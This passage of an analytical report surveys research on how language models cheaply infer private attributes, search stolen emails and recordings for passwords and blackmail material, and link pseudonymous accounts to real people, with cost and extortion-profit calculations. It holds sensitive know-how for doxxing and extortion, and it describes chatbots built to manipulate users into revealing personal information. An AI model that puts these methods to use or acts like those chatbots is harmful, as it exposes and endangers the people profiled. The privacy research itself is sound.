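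Khan and colleagues also found that AutoProfiler, a more elaborate system, did no better than the one-pass method. Du and colleagues had reported that AutoProfiler was more accurate on every SynthPAI attribute, by more than 20 points on occupation. In the 2026 comparison, which used a newer model and somewhat lenient scoring, AutoProfiler got 88.3% on SynthPAI and the one-pass method got 88.7%. On the real Reddit users, AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208, mostly failing on those with long histories, and its score fell to 57.0% with the failures included. The one-pass method failed on seven people who had written more than the model could take in at once. If these results hold up, an intruder loses little accuracy by using the cheapest approach.

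GraphProfiler records which posts each inference came from, and was correct about 84.6% of the time on the same users. A typical inference relied on about 3% of a person's posts. In a test on 30 users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, it still got 73% of them right after those posts were deleted, because other posts contained similar clues.

### Sensitive and rare facts

An intruder may care more about whether somebody is pregnant, in debt or addicted to something than about their age, sex or place of birth, but there is weaker evidence on how well models infer such facts. Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users and collected an average of 86 facts about each. More than half were sensitive, such as health conditions, money problems or family matters. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 facts. The system had rated nearly all of these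 as high-confidence, and the researchers agreed with every one it had rated that way. But they could check only whether the posts supported a fact, not whether it was true.

Rarity causes a further problem. The *base rate* is the share of the examined population for whom the thing sought is true. If *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of everyone else whom the model flags by mistake, then

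precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose that 1% of a forum's 100,000 users are pregnant, and that a model recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 900 users who are pregnant and 1,980 who aren't, so only 31% of the users it flags are pregnant, even though it is wrong about only 2% of all users. That precision is good enough for a shop that sends baby advertisements, but not for an extortionist who loses as much from a mistake as he gains from a success.

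### Photographs

Pictures can reveal the same facts as text. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected photographs from Reddit that mostly showed rooms and objects. In one example, a football team's logo on a dormitory wall suggests that the occupant comes from Wisconsin. GPT4-V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images, correctly inferred 77.6% of 554 attributes. It got 76.4% right when no part of a person was visible. Income was again the hardest, at 46.3%. The model scored 87% on where people lived when naming the right country counted as a success, but only about 59% on the more precise location.

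The researchers again used their own reading of the pictures as the correct answers, though they discarded any that contradicted the poster's last 100 comments. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) extends the approach to several photographs by the same person and reports that considering them together makes the inferences more accurate. It also covers more abstract traits, such as health and psychology.

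Recent models are good at working out where a photograph was taken. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24% of a set of Flickr photographs within one kilometre of the correct location, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17%. On street-level images from around the world, Gemini named the right country 66% of the time and GPT 58%.

Specialised programs had seemed better than general models at working out where a photograph was taken, but Jiang and colleagues found that most of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures the programs had already seen. The programs could therefore recognise the photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When they removed this overlap, the leading program's accuracy on countries fell from 74% to 47%, and the two general models took first and second place. An intruder therefore has little reason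 to build a specialised system. However, locating a holiday photograph to within a kilometre does not reveal where the photographer lives.

### How much cheaper is it?

Staab and colleagues compared the cost of using GPT-4 with the cost of their own labour. Two people spent about eight hours a day for seven days on the 520 profiles. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, those 112 hours would have cost about $2,250, or $4.33 per profile. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or 4 cents per profile. At these rates, a million profiles would cost $4.3 million with human labour and $38,000 with GPT-4.

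The estimated cost of human work depends heavily on the assumed wage. Du and colleagues assumed $30 an hour. Tömekçe and colleagues used their institution's rate of about $35, which differs from Staab's figure even though they work in the same department. The last column of the table replaces all three wages with $17.14, the hourly cost of hiring people through Prolific.

| Study | Human work | Wage | Cost for people | Cost for model | Times cheaper | Times cheaper at $17.14 |
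|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | 112 hours for 520 profiles | $20 | $2,240 | $20 | 112 | 96 |
| Tömekçe and colleagues | 40 hours for 554 labels | $35 | $1,400 | $12 | 117 | 57 |
| Du and colleagues | 1 hour for one Twitter user | $30 | $30 | $0.59 | 51 | 29 |

The number of hours people need is uncertain too. In all three studies, the researchers did the human work themselves. Staab's readers also rated the difficulty of each answer, and they spent more than half an hour on some long profiles. Someone who only wanted a city and an income band would work faster. But even if people needed a third of the time, the model in Staab's study would still be more than 30 times cheaper at the original wage.

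Staab and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 was 240 times faster than people is weaker, because they compare total hours of human labour with the time GPT-4 took running eight requests in parallel. Eight people sharing the work would have finished in 14 hours, and the model was about 30 times faster than that. Its practical advantage is that an intruder can run more requests at once, up to the provider's limit, without hiring anyone.

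None of these figures includes the cost of checking. If a person reviewed 5% of the Reddit profiles at $4.33 each, that would add about 22 cents to the average cost per profile, more than five times the model's cost per profile.

Prices have since fallen. In the 2023 study, a profile had at most about 3,000 tokens of comments. Processing a million profiles of that length, each with another 500 tokens of instructions and 600 of output, would cost about $650 with GPT-6 Luna at its October 2026 price. This assumes Luna is at least as good at the task as GPT-4 was, which seems safe given how much cheap models have improved.

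AutoProfiler shows how quickly agents can use up such savings. The average Twitter user in its test had written about 2,600 words, or about 3,400 tokens, but the four agents processed about 91,000 input tokens per user because they repeatedly passed instructions and results to one another. At Luna's price, profiling a million users this way would cost $13,600. That is far less than the $30 million it would cost to have people spend an hour on each user, but about 20 times the price of the simpler method, which did at least as well in the 2026 comparison.

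### Chatbots that ask questions

An intruder who has no text from people can try to get them to write some. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that makes casual conversation while secretly trying to learn users' location, age and sex. They considered it unethical to test this on real people, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex, which random guessing would get right about half the time.

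A simulated user has no reason to become suspicious or bored, so the result shows only that a model can carry out such a conversation. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested the idea in a randomised trial with 502 real people. Chatbots designed to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy and kept users from perceiving much risk.

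Unlike reading old posts, this kind of intrusion requires someone to first persuade people to use a chatbot. Companies that run popular assistants have already done so. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that everyday conversations with these assistants routinely contain sensitive information, and that what they reveal about a person can build up over repeated use. Anyone who obtains the conversation records, lawfully or not, can simply read them.

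## Searching private files for damaging facts

People write things in private emails that they would never post on a forum, so someone who steals a mailbox or downloads a leaked archive has richer material than the woman's 3,000 comments. But there is often too much of it for anyone to read, and most of it is worthless to a thief. Searching it is profitable only if the few valuable passages bring in more money than they cost to find. Carlini and colleagues tested this on emails, photographs, phone calls and scanned documents.

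They use the measure of an attack's value mentioned earlier, which they adapted from research on ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − fixed cost

Finding a weakness in a program and building an attack on it is a fixed cost for the criminal. It is about the same whether the attack reaches a thousand people or a million, so criminals do best when they spread it over many victims. Ransomware suits this approach because almost everybody wants their files back, and the criminal doesn't need to know what is in them.

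### Many victims or a tailored attack

Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people and tailoring the attack to each one. A gang could put months of work into robbing one bank, or send the same crude email to millions of people. Tailoring took human labour, so gangs could almost never do it on a large scale, and ordinary people were safe from attacks as carefully tailored as a bank robbery.

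Splitting the profit per victim into the average takings, *g*, and the cost of tailoring, *c*, makes the choice clearer. With *n* victims and a fixed cost of *F*,

value = *n*(*g* − *c*) − *F*.

Suppose a gang controls 10,000 computers and earns an average of $5 from each with a standard ransom demand, since most victims pay nothing. If it searched each owner's files for something more valuable, it could earn an average of $50 before the cost of searching. Paying a person $17.14 an hour, the cost of a worker on Prolific, to spend ten hours on each computer would cost $171, so the gang would lose an average of $121 per victim. If a model did the reading for $20 per computer, the gang would keep an average of $30, six times what the standard demand earns. The gang's fixed costs are the same either way, so they don't affect whether searching the files is worthwhile.

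This example assumes larger takings, and Carlini and colleagues give a reason to expect them. Recovering files is rarely what a victim would pay most for, especially a victim with backups. Many gangs already threaten to publish what they have stolen, but they choose the material crudely and often threaten to release gigabytes at once. A model could pick out what the victim most wants to hide. Carlini (2025) goes further in *Are large language models worth it?* He accepts that a person is unlikely to have any particular secret, such as an affair or a lie on a CV, but thinks that almost everyone has something a blackmailer could use (quoted in Willison, 2025).

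In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that automation could make small victims worth the trouble. They note that average ransom payments had passed $2 million by 2025 and that gangs preferred a few large targets to many small ones. They built a prototype that cost about $0.70 for a complete run. On a simulated personal computer, two freely available models picked out 78% and 83% of ten sensitive files that the researchers had planted. On an industrial controller, where the important files were not personal, they found only 38% and 48%. The cost was low partly because the prototype read so little. A run used about 23,000 tokens, or roughly 17,000 words, a tiny part of what most people keep on a computer.

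Neither group's figures cover everything a criminal must spend. Raz and colleagues left out how the attacker gets into the computer and how the victim negotiates and pays. Carlini and colleagues' equation has no term for the risk of arrest.

### Passwords in half a million emails

Carlini and colleagues' main test used half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. Enron went bankrupt after an accounting fraud, and its emails later became public. The researchers first tested extraction by searching the emails for passwords.

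Companies already use scanning software to catch such secrets before they leak. One such program, from Google, processed the whole collection for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords with a precision just under 70%. Language models found over 600 with a precision above 95%, but even the cheapest ones cost roughly $60 to $100.

The models therefore cost at least 40 times as much as the software they would replace, but far less than people. If a person took 30 seconds over each email, reading half a million of them would take almost 4,200 hours and cost about $71,000 at Prolific's rate, at least 700 times as much as using the models. Whether the models count as cheap depends on what the intruder would otherwise have used, which for finding passwords in English text was software rather than a human reader.

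Choosing the model over the scanner makes sense if each additional find is worth more than

(model's cost − scanner's cost) / (number of additional finds).

Carlini and colleagues put this break-even value at $0.40 for a password and $4.48 for a credit card number. (The rounded figures for passwords give $0.20 to $0.33.) The value is higher for card numbers because the model found far fewer additional ones for the same money.

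This calculation assumes that removing false alarms is free, and paying someone to do it would eliminate most of the scanner's price advantage. If a person spent 30 seconds on each reported password at Prolific's rate, every check would cost 14 cents. The scanner would report about 430 passwords, 300 of them real, and checking them would raise its total cost from $1.50 to about $63. The model would report about 630, 600 of them real, for a total of $150 to $190. Each real password would then cost 21 cents with the scanner and 25 to 32 cents with the model.

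Carlini and colleagues caution against applying these amounts to modern mailboxes, since people share passwords by email far less than they did in 2002.

### Where scanning software fails

Scanners look for particular patterns and keywords, so they do badly on material in a form their designers didn't expect. Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 of the Enron documents, half of which contained passwords, and had them translated into other languages. The scanner did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found only 21 out of 500. The number found by the language model varied by no more than 6% between languages. A thief with a stolen archive in Bengali would therefore have to compare the model's price with the price of hiring someone who reads Bengali.

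Scanned paper causes similar trouble. In March 2025 the US government released 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, some of which contained people's Social Security numbers. A language model that read the images reported 767 possible numbers, of which 708 were correct. The scanning software works only on text, so the researchers first converted the pages with Tesseract, a popular image-to-text program. Tesseract transcribed only 369 of the numbers correctly, and the scanning software recognised just 142, because it looks for nearby words such as "social security number", which Tesseract had often garbled or moved.

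Anyone could download these pages, so the people whose numbers they contained were protected mainly by the work of reading them. At a minute per page, a person would need about 1,400 hours, which would cost $24,000. Carlini and colleagues don't give the model's cost for this test. If each page takes 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would process them all for about $130, or 18 cents per correct number.

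Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, searched another public collection that hardly anyone reads. Scientists who post a paper on the arXiv website usually upload its source files too, including comments that don't appear in the finished paper. The researchers took the files of 100,000 papers and used ordinary software to remove repetitive and meaningless comments, which made up almost 90% of the text. They then ran the rest through a freely available model for about $50. The model found 47 passwords or similar credentials, at $1.07 each, and flagged almost 7,000 cases of personal information and almost 3,300 of disagreements between co-authors. The researchers checked every credential by hand, but only about a tenth of the other findings.

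They had chosen the model by testing 25 candidates on 300 invented comments, 50 of which contained credentials. The chosen model found all 50, with two false alarms, while TruffleHog, an older scanner, found four. GPT-5 labelled 83% of the comments entirely correctly, compared with 80% for the chosen model, but an intruder would have paid about $840 to label the full collection with GPT-5, about 17 times as much.

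Simple pattern searches, an older method, still found some of the most serious leaks. In about an hour on a laptop, they covered the comments from all the papers and found nearly 650 links to private files and folders. About two thirds of the linked material was open to anyone who had the link. Links have a predictable form, so a language model adds little to the search for them. Downloading the papers cost $37, on top of the $50 spent on reading them.

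### An affair

Passwords and Social Security numbers can appear in a single email or page, but the most striking result in the Enron test came from connecting several emails. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, the emails of one employee at a time and had it describe the people each employee wrote to. It reported that an options trader was having an affair with a colleague. He discussed groceries and errands with a woman who appeared to be his wife, and exchanged flirtatious messages with the colleague, whom he met in secret.

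The model had to infer the affair by comparing two sets of messages, rather than extract it from the text. A scanner cannot search for an affair because no pattern of characters marks one. The only real alternative was for a person to read the whole mailbox, and nobody would have paid for that without already suspecting something.

The cheap models that had found the passwords could not reliably find damaging facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could, but running it over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, each of the 150 mailboxes would have cost $20. A person would need roughly a day to read one mailbox, and $20 pays for about an hour of their time. But most of the mailboxes might contain nothing worth selling.

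### Photographs, phone calls and web images

The cost of a find depends as much on how rare the material is as on the price of reading:

cost per find = cost per item / share of items that yield a find.

That share varied widely across three of the tests. In the first, one of the researchers supplied 540 photographs he had taken with his phone in 2024. A freely available model described each picture, and Claude summarised the descriptions. Together they recovered relatives' names, birth dates, addresses and occupations from photographed documents, worked out where the researcher had travelled, and found medical information on an invoice. At one cent per picture, Carlini and colleagues' estimate for a different set of images, the descriptions would have cost $5.40. The result comes from a single person's phone, and the researchers don't present it as typical.

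The second collection was 680 recordings of phone calls and meetings at Enron, almost 23 hours in all. For up to $15, a Google model transcribed them and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, along with a handful of remarks about illegal acts and some secret codes or card numbers. In one conversation, two men appeared to be inventing a reason to shut down equipment to manipulate the energy supply. Paying people just to listen to the recordings would have cost almost $400 at Prolific's rate. Another pass over the transcripts, for less than $2, found private matters, including an employee who was looking for another job and had a father in failing health. But the archive serves mainly to document Enron's misconduct, so incriminating calls are probably much more common in it than in an ordinary company's recordings.

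For the third test, Carlini and colleagues searched one million random images from LAION, a public collection of five billion pictures from the web. The search cost about one cent per image, or roughly $10,000 in total. The model flagged 210 images as financially sensitive. Most were harmless, such as stock photographs and mock credit cards, and only 12 showed real people's sensitive financial information, so each real find cost about $830.

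The model wrongly flagged only about one image in 5,000, but real cases were so rare that 94% of its warnings were false. Nobody checked the images it did not flag, so its recall is unknown. The $830 figure also makes the model look somewhat worse than it was, because the same search turned up other kinds of sensitive pictures that the researchers did not count.

### Which searches are still too expensive?

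Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. The table shows estimates of what four of the searches would cost in late 2026. The estimates for recordings and images use Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and assume 1,000 input tokens per image. The estimate for emails uses Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model on Anthropic's price list. All the estimates assume that these small models do at least as well as the ones in the original tests.

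| Search | Cost in the study | Real finds | Cost per find | Cost in late 2026 | Cost per find in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords in emails | $60–100 | 600 | $0.10–0.17 | $40–70 | $0.07–0.12 |
| An affair in emails | about $3,000 | 1 | $3,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Incriminating phone calls | $15 | 3 | $5 | $2 | $0.70 |
| Financial documents in web images | $10,000 | 12 | $830 | $325 | $27 |

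The password search has become only a little cheaper. The smallest models could already do it in 2025, and the price of that class of model has since fallen from about $0.15 to $0.10 per million input tokens. Even at half price for customers who can wait, the model would cost at least 13 times as much as the old scanner. But this search was never really too expensive, because it paid for itself if a password was worth at least 40 cents.

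It is also unclear whether the verdict ever applied to the phone calls. Anyone who already had the recordings could pay $15 to search them, and a single incriminating conversation could be worth far more than that to a blackmailer.

It is now doubtful whether searching the web images would be profitable. A thief would need to make about $30 from each document to cover the search, including the cost of checking false alarms. That is possible, but searching a stolen phone or mailbox would probably yield more for the same money than a random search of the web.

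The affair is the hardest case to judge. Leading models have not become cheaper per token. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successor cost $3 per million input tokens in 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon now costs $4 on Google Cloud. If only a leading model can find a secret, the 2025 conclusion still holds. The $500 estimate assumes that a small model now matches the strong model of 2024. It also includes a surcharge, because reading a mailbox as a whole requires long inputs, and Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for inputs longer than 100,000 tokens.

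Even $500 for 150 mailboxes, or $3.33 each, pays only if enough of them contain something useful and enough victims pay. The average payment must exceed

*c*/(*b* × *q*),

where *c* is the cost of reading a mailbox, *b* is the share of mailboxes with a usable secret, and *q* is the share of those victims who pay. Suppose that one mailbox in 150 contains such a secret and one victim in ten pays. At the 2025 cost of $20 per mailbox, each payment would have to exceed $30,000. At $3.33 it would have to exceed $5,000, which is still a great deal to demand from an ordinary person.

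If Carlini is right that almost everyone has something to hide, and the model can find it, the necessary payment drops to about $33. His claim about people therefore changes the payment by a factor of 150, while the fall in price changes it by a factor of six. The Enron emails are weak evidence either way, because people probably keep most of their secrets out of their work email, and Carlini and colleagues offer the affair as an example rather than a full count of what the model found.

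## Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

The Enron mailboxes came with their owners' names, but the woman on the forum is known only by a nickname, so an intruder who learns which drug she takes still can't tell her employer. A description such as "nurse, early forties, lives near a certain tram line" fits many people. With some kinds of data, researchers could identify one person from such a description long before language models existed.

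### When the data came in tables

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, sex and date of birth are enough to single out 87% of the US population, as Lermen and colleagues recount. Rough arithmetic explains why so little is enough. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 58,400 combinations. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is

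(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 84%.

In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) state that a few facts, none of them unique, can together identify a person. They say that picking out one person in the world takes 33 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of people who fit. Someone's sex gives one bit. A fact that is true of one person in a thousand gives about ten, so four such facts would be more than enough if they were unrelated. Related facts add less. For example, if someone is already known to be a nurse, learning that they work night shifts adds little, because so many nurses do.

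Their essay looks back on an attack they published in 2008. Netflix had released film ratings without names, and they matched these to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared the films, ratings and dates in two records. It gave more weight to obscure films, because two people are less likely to share those by chance, and it accepted the best match only if that match scored clearly higher than the second best. When Lermen and colleagues rebuilt the method for comparison, they gave each film a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of ratings it had. A film with ten ratings then counts almost five times as much as one with 100,000.

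Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave the same task to language models. They drew 1,000 Netflix users at random and took between two and eight ratings from one user's history. They changed about half of them by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. An agent with only plain-language instructions had to find the user among the thousand. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found the user 99.0% of the time and the 2008 method 98.3%. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the user 79.2% of the time and the 2008 method 56.0%.

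That gap is the study's headline result, but it depends on the settings and the model. The older method reached 60.2% when it allowed for dates three weeks apart, while Claude 4.5 reached 53.3%. On data already in a table, a model may therefore do better or slightly worse than a program from 2008. Using a model mainly saves the attacker the work of designing the program.

The woman's comments aren't arranged in columns for film, rating and date, so a person would have had to read all 3,000 and fill in a table before running the 2008 method on them. Models can now do this reading and sorting, as the studies of attribute inference show. Du and colleagues then used the facts that AutoProfiler had inferred about Reddit users to narrow down who they might be on LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their real names. According to Lermen and colleagues, however, that study still relied on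 manual searches of LinkedIn.

### Four stages

Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process. In one test they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A stalker who knows his victim's name and wants to find her secret account has the same problem. The method has four stages:

1. Extract. A model reads each user's posts and writes a short profile of the person's work, places and interests.
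2. Search. Another model turns each profile into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A computer then finds the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to the target's.
3. Reason. A cheap model reads those 100 profiles and picks one or gives up. A stronger model checks the pick against the target.
4. Calibrate. The stronger model also gives a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold yields fewer names, but more of them are right.

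The search stage keeps the cost low. Suppose each profile is 500 tokens long. A leading model that charges $8 per million input tokens would cost $356 to compare one target with all 89,000 accounts. The search stage compares lists of numbers instead, which costs almost nothing. A model as cheap as GPT-6 Luna can then read the 100 closest profiles for half a cent. The leading model can examine the final pair for about nine cents, if it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at $40 per million.

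The attacker must first pay to extract a profile for every account in the pool. At Luna's price, reading the woman's entire history in one pass would cost 2.4 cents, and reading 89,000 histories of that length would cost about $2,100. The attacker can reuse the profiles in every later search, which spreads the cost across searches, as in bulk labelling.

### How many accounts could they match?

The researchers also tested the method on Reddit users. They split each user's comment history in two by date, discarded a year of comments from the middle, and tried to match 5,000 earlier halves to the right later halves among 10,000. This resembles finding someone who has abandoned one account and opened another. For calibration, they used a tournament in which a small model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible. Fifteen rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each were enough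 to rank all the matches. An attacker with a single target can't use the tournament, because it needs many matches to compare.

The table gives recall, the share of people correctly matched, at two levels of precision.

| Method | Hacker News, 90% precision | Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit halves, 90% precision | Reddit halves, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 method, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
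| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With tournament | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Embeddings can produce a good shortlist but often fail to pick the right profile from it. In the Reddit test, the right profile ranked first only about 60% of the time but was among the closest 15 about 80% of the time. Embeddings also give little indication of which matches to trust, so the search stage alone does badly at 99% precision. Part of the large gain from reasoning on Hacker News comes from the stronger model's confidence scores.

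The 45.1% figure is less exact than it looks. At 99% precision, about 445 correct matches come with only four or five wrong ones, so a few confident mistakes can move the threshold a long way. In a separate analysis that varied the size of the pool, Lermen and colleagues got 33.0% at the same precision with all 89,000 accounts. At 90% precision the two analyses nearly agree, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

The 2008 method, which scored near zero, was built for film ratings, but these tests gave it lists of job attributes or of the forums where people had posted. The researchers therefore ran a third test using film ratings. They took 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in smaller ones, had a model turn the posts into ratings, and tried to match the two sets using film opinions alone. The new method matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision and only 2.8% at 99%, while the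 older one matched almost nobody.

Most of these people had revealed very little. Almost half had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of that group and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The amount and variety of what someone has written therefore matter at least as much as the method. Ten years of comments about work, travel and illness would give an attacker far more information than a few opinions about horror films.

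### One million candidates

A large platform has many more accounts than any of these tests. Lermen and colleagues made two separate projections to a pool of one million, both at 90% precision. For Hacker News, they fitted a straight line to the results from smaller pools:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*),

where *N* is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points, so a million candidates would leave recall at about 45%. For the Reddit histories split by date, the same kind of calculation gives about 35%.

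The Hacker News estimate is more reliable than the Reddit one because it extrapolates to a pool only 11 times larger than the largest one tested. The Reddit estimate extrapolates from pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 accounts to a pool of a million, which is 100 times larger than the largest one tested. The researchers call the Reddit extrapolation coarse and warn of large margins of error. Either trend may stop being linear in larger pools. Both estimates also assume that every target has an account in the pool. If a target has none, an attacker can only give up or name the wrong person.

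### An agent with a search engine

Matching works only if the attacker already has a pool of candidates. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent a summary of someone's posts and let it search the web for the author. They tested it on 338 Hacker News users, two small groups from Reddit, and a group of scientists Anthropic had interviewed. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On Hacker News, 226 of the 338 attempts succeeded, so each correct identification cost $1.50 to $6. The last column of the table applies the same range of prices to the other groups.

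| People | Attempts | Correct | Wrong | No name given | Precision | Cost per correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | $1.50–6.00 |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | $1.90–7.70 |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | $4.00–16.00 |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% | $3.70–14.70 |

(The published counts for Hacker News omit one person.) After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of the career-advice posts contained only general talk about software jobs, with no employer or project to search for. The forum user is probably more like the people who wrote these posts than like the Hacker News users.

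The researchers say the AI agent did in minutes what could take an investigator hours. Two hours of an investigator's time would cost $100 at $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent. That is 25 to 100 times the cost of an attempt by the AI agent, a difference that would easily pass their tenfold test. But no investigator tried to identify the people behind these profiles, so both the hours and the success rate of a human searcher are guesses.

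A million attempts at these prices would cost $1 million to $4 million, compared with about $650 to infer a million people's attributes with Luna.

### People who had already named themselves

Lermen and colleagues did not run these tests on Hacker News or Reddit users who were trying to stay anonymous, because that would have exposed anyone the agent identified correctly, and the researchers would have had no reliable way to check its answers. All 338 Hacker News users had posted links to their own LinkedIn profiles. Before the test, a model removed the links, names and account handles, but it left in universities, local businesses and colleagues' names. As a commenter on their online summary objected, these users weren't trying to stay anonymous, and people who are would presumably share less.

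The researchers accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar in real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an ordinary user. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because the rate varied between groups. The agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 3% of the career-advice group and 20% of the academics, though 25 academics are too few for a firm conclusion.

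Precision would fall if the agent correctly identified fewer people, even if its rate of wrong guesses stayed the same. Suppose the agent could identify only a tenth of ordinary users, or 34 out of 338, and still named the wrong person 25 times. Its precision would fall from 90% to 58%. The attacker could require more confidence before accepting a name, but would then lose some of the 34 correct identifications.

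The tests on split Reddit histories avoid this bias because they include people who never revealed their identities. Their weakness is that both halves of each history come from one account, whereas someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness may avoid the subjects and habits of the first.

### Interviews with 1,250 professionals

The closest thing to a test on people who expected anonymity used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. A model had conducted the 1,250 interviews, which were about how people use AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publishing them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had a model select, from the 125 interviews with scientists, the 24 that seemed to mention published work. An agent then searched the web for the publications and found them in six cases. Each attempt took about four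 minutes and cost less than 50 cents, so each success cost less than $2.

Some of the six publications were theses, whose single author must be the interviewee, while a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Being identified could harm some of the scientists, who had implied criticism of their colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules.

When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you".

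Other researchers have repeated the attack. Lermen and colleagues had their agent try 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. Ko and colleagues confirmed six, but can't tell whether they are the same six that Li found. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covered all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%, with a higher rate among the scientists than in the other groups.

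These counts are uncertain because Anthropic has not published the participants' names. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for each promising interview and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This removes lucky guesses, but a mistake repeated across searches could still be counted as a match.

The 3.4% is much lower than the 67% on Hacker News, and it comes from people who had not linked their words to their names. It may understate the danger to someone like the woman on the forum, since a single interview contains far less than ten years of comments. But it could also be too high for her, because scientists, unlike most nurses, publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names.

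Wen and Li had a model write 822 imaginary interviews based on real people who had answered questions on a Reddit forum under their own names, so that they could check whether each identification was correct. The five best combinations of model and setting identified 47% to 48% of these people. Across the six strongest combinations, 18% to 45% of all the names given were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model had marked as high-confidence, so an attacker could tell which names to trust.

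Success depended heavily on occupation. The set-ups correctly named an average of 51% of the professors with high confidence, but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, research field and publications together identify one person, while a whole cast shares each film credit.

### Searching or remembering?

A model might also recognise people because its training data included text about them. Lermen and colleagues reply that their results improved when the model reasoned for longer, which memorisation alone would not explain. They suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn. They add that memorisation would not make the attack less harmful, since so many platforms are in the training data.

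Wen and Li found that models can identify some people from memory. Without web access, three freely available models still named between 15% and 28% of the people behind the imaginary interviews. With access, two of the three reached 47% or 48%, and in about half of their successes they had searched for the right name before it appeared in any result. An attacker benefits whether the name comes from memory or from search. But the people in this test were journalists, filmmakers, company founders and others with a public presence. A model is unlikely to have memorized anything about a nurse without one, so it would have to rely on search to identify her.

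Even the best set-up retrieved a page naming the interviewee only 53% of the time, but when such a page appeared, the models named the right person in 91% of cases. Better access to search engines and databases might therefore help an attacker more than a more capable model would.

Judging by the token counts in this study, agents have also become cheaper to run. GPT-5.6 Terra named 38.9% of the people, using about 16,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens on each. Even at a leading model's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that comes to 14 cents per person. The maximum of ten searches would add ten cents at Anthropic's rate of a cent each, so each correct name would cost at most about 62 cents. At its highest reasoning setting, Terra named 48.1% but used about four times as many tokens, raising the cost of a correct name to as much as $1.36. The cheaper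 setting would therefore be better for an attacker who doesn't care which people they identify.

### Search histories and chatbot conversations

People also leave long records with companies that promise to keep them private or to remove names before sharing them. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' searches with the names removed. Ko and colleagues chose 40 of these histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. Because the researchers had picked promising histories, the result is weak evidence of how easily an average user could be identified.

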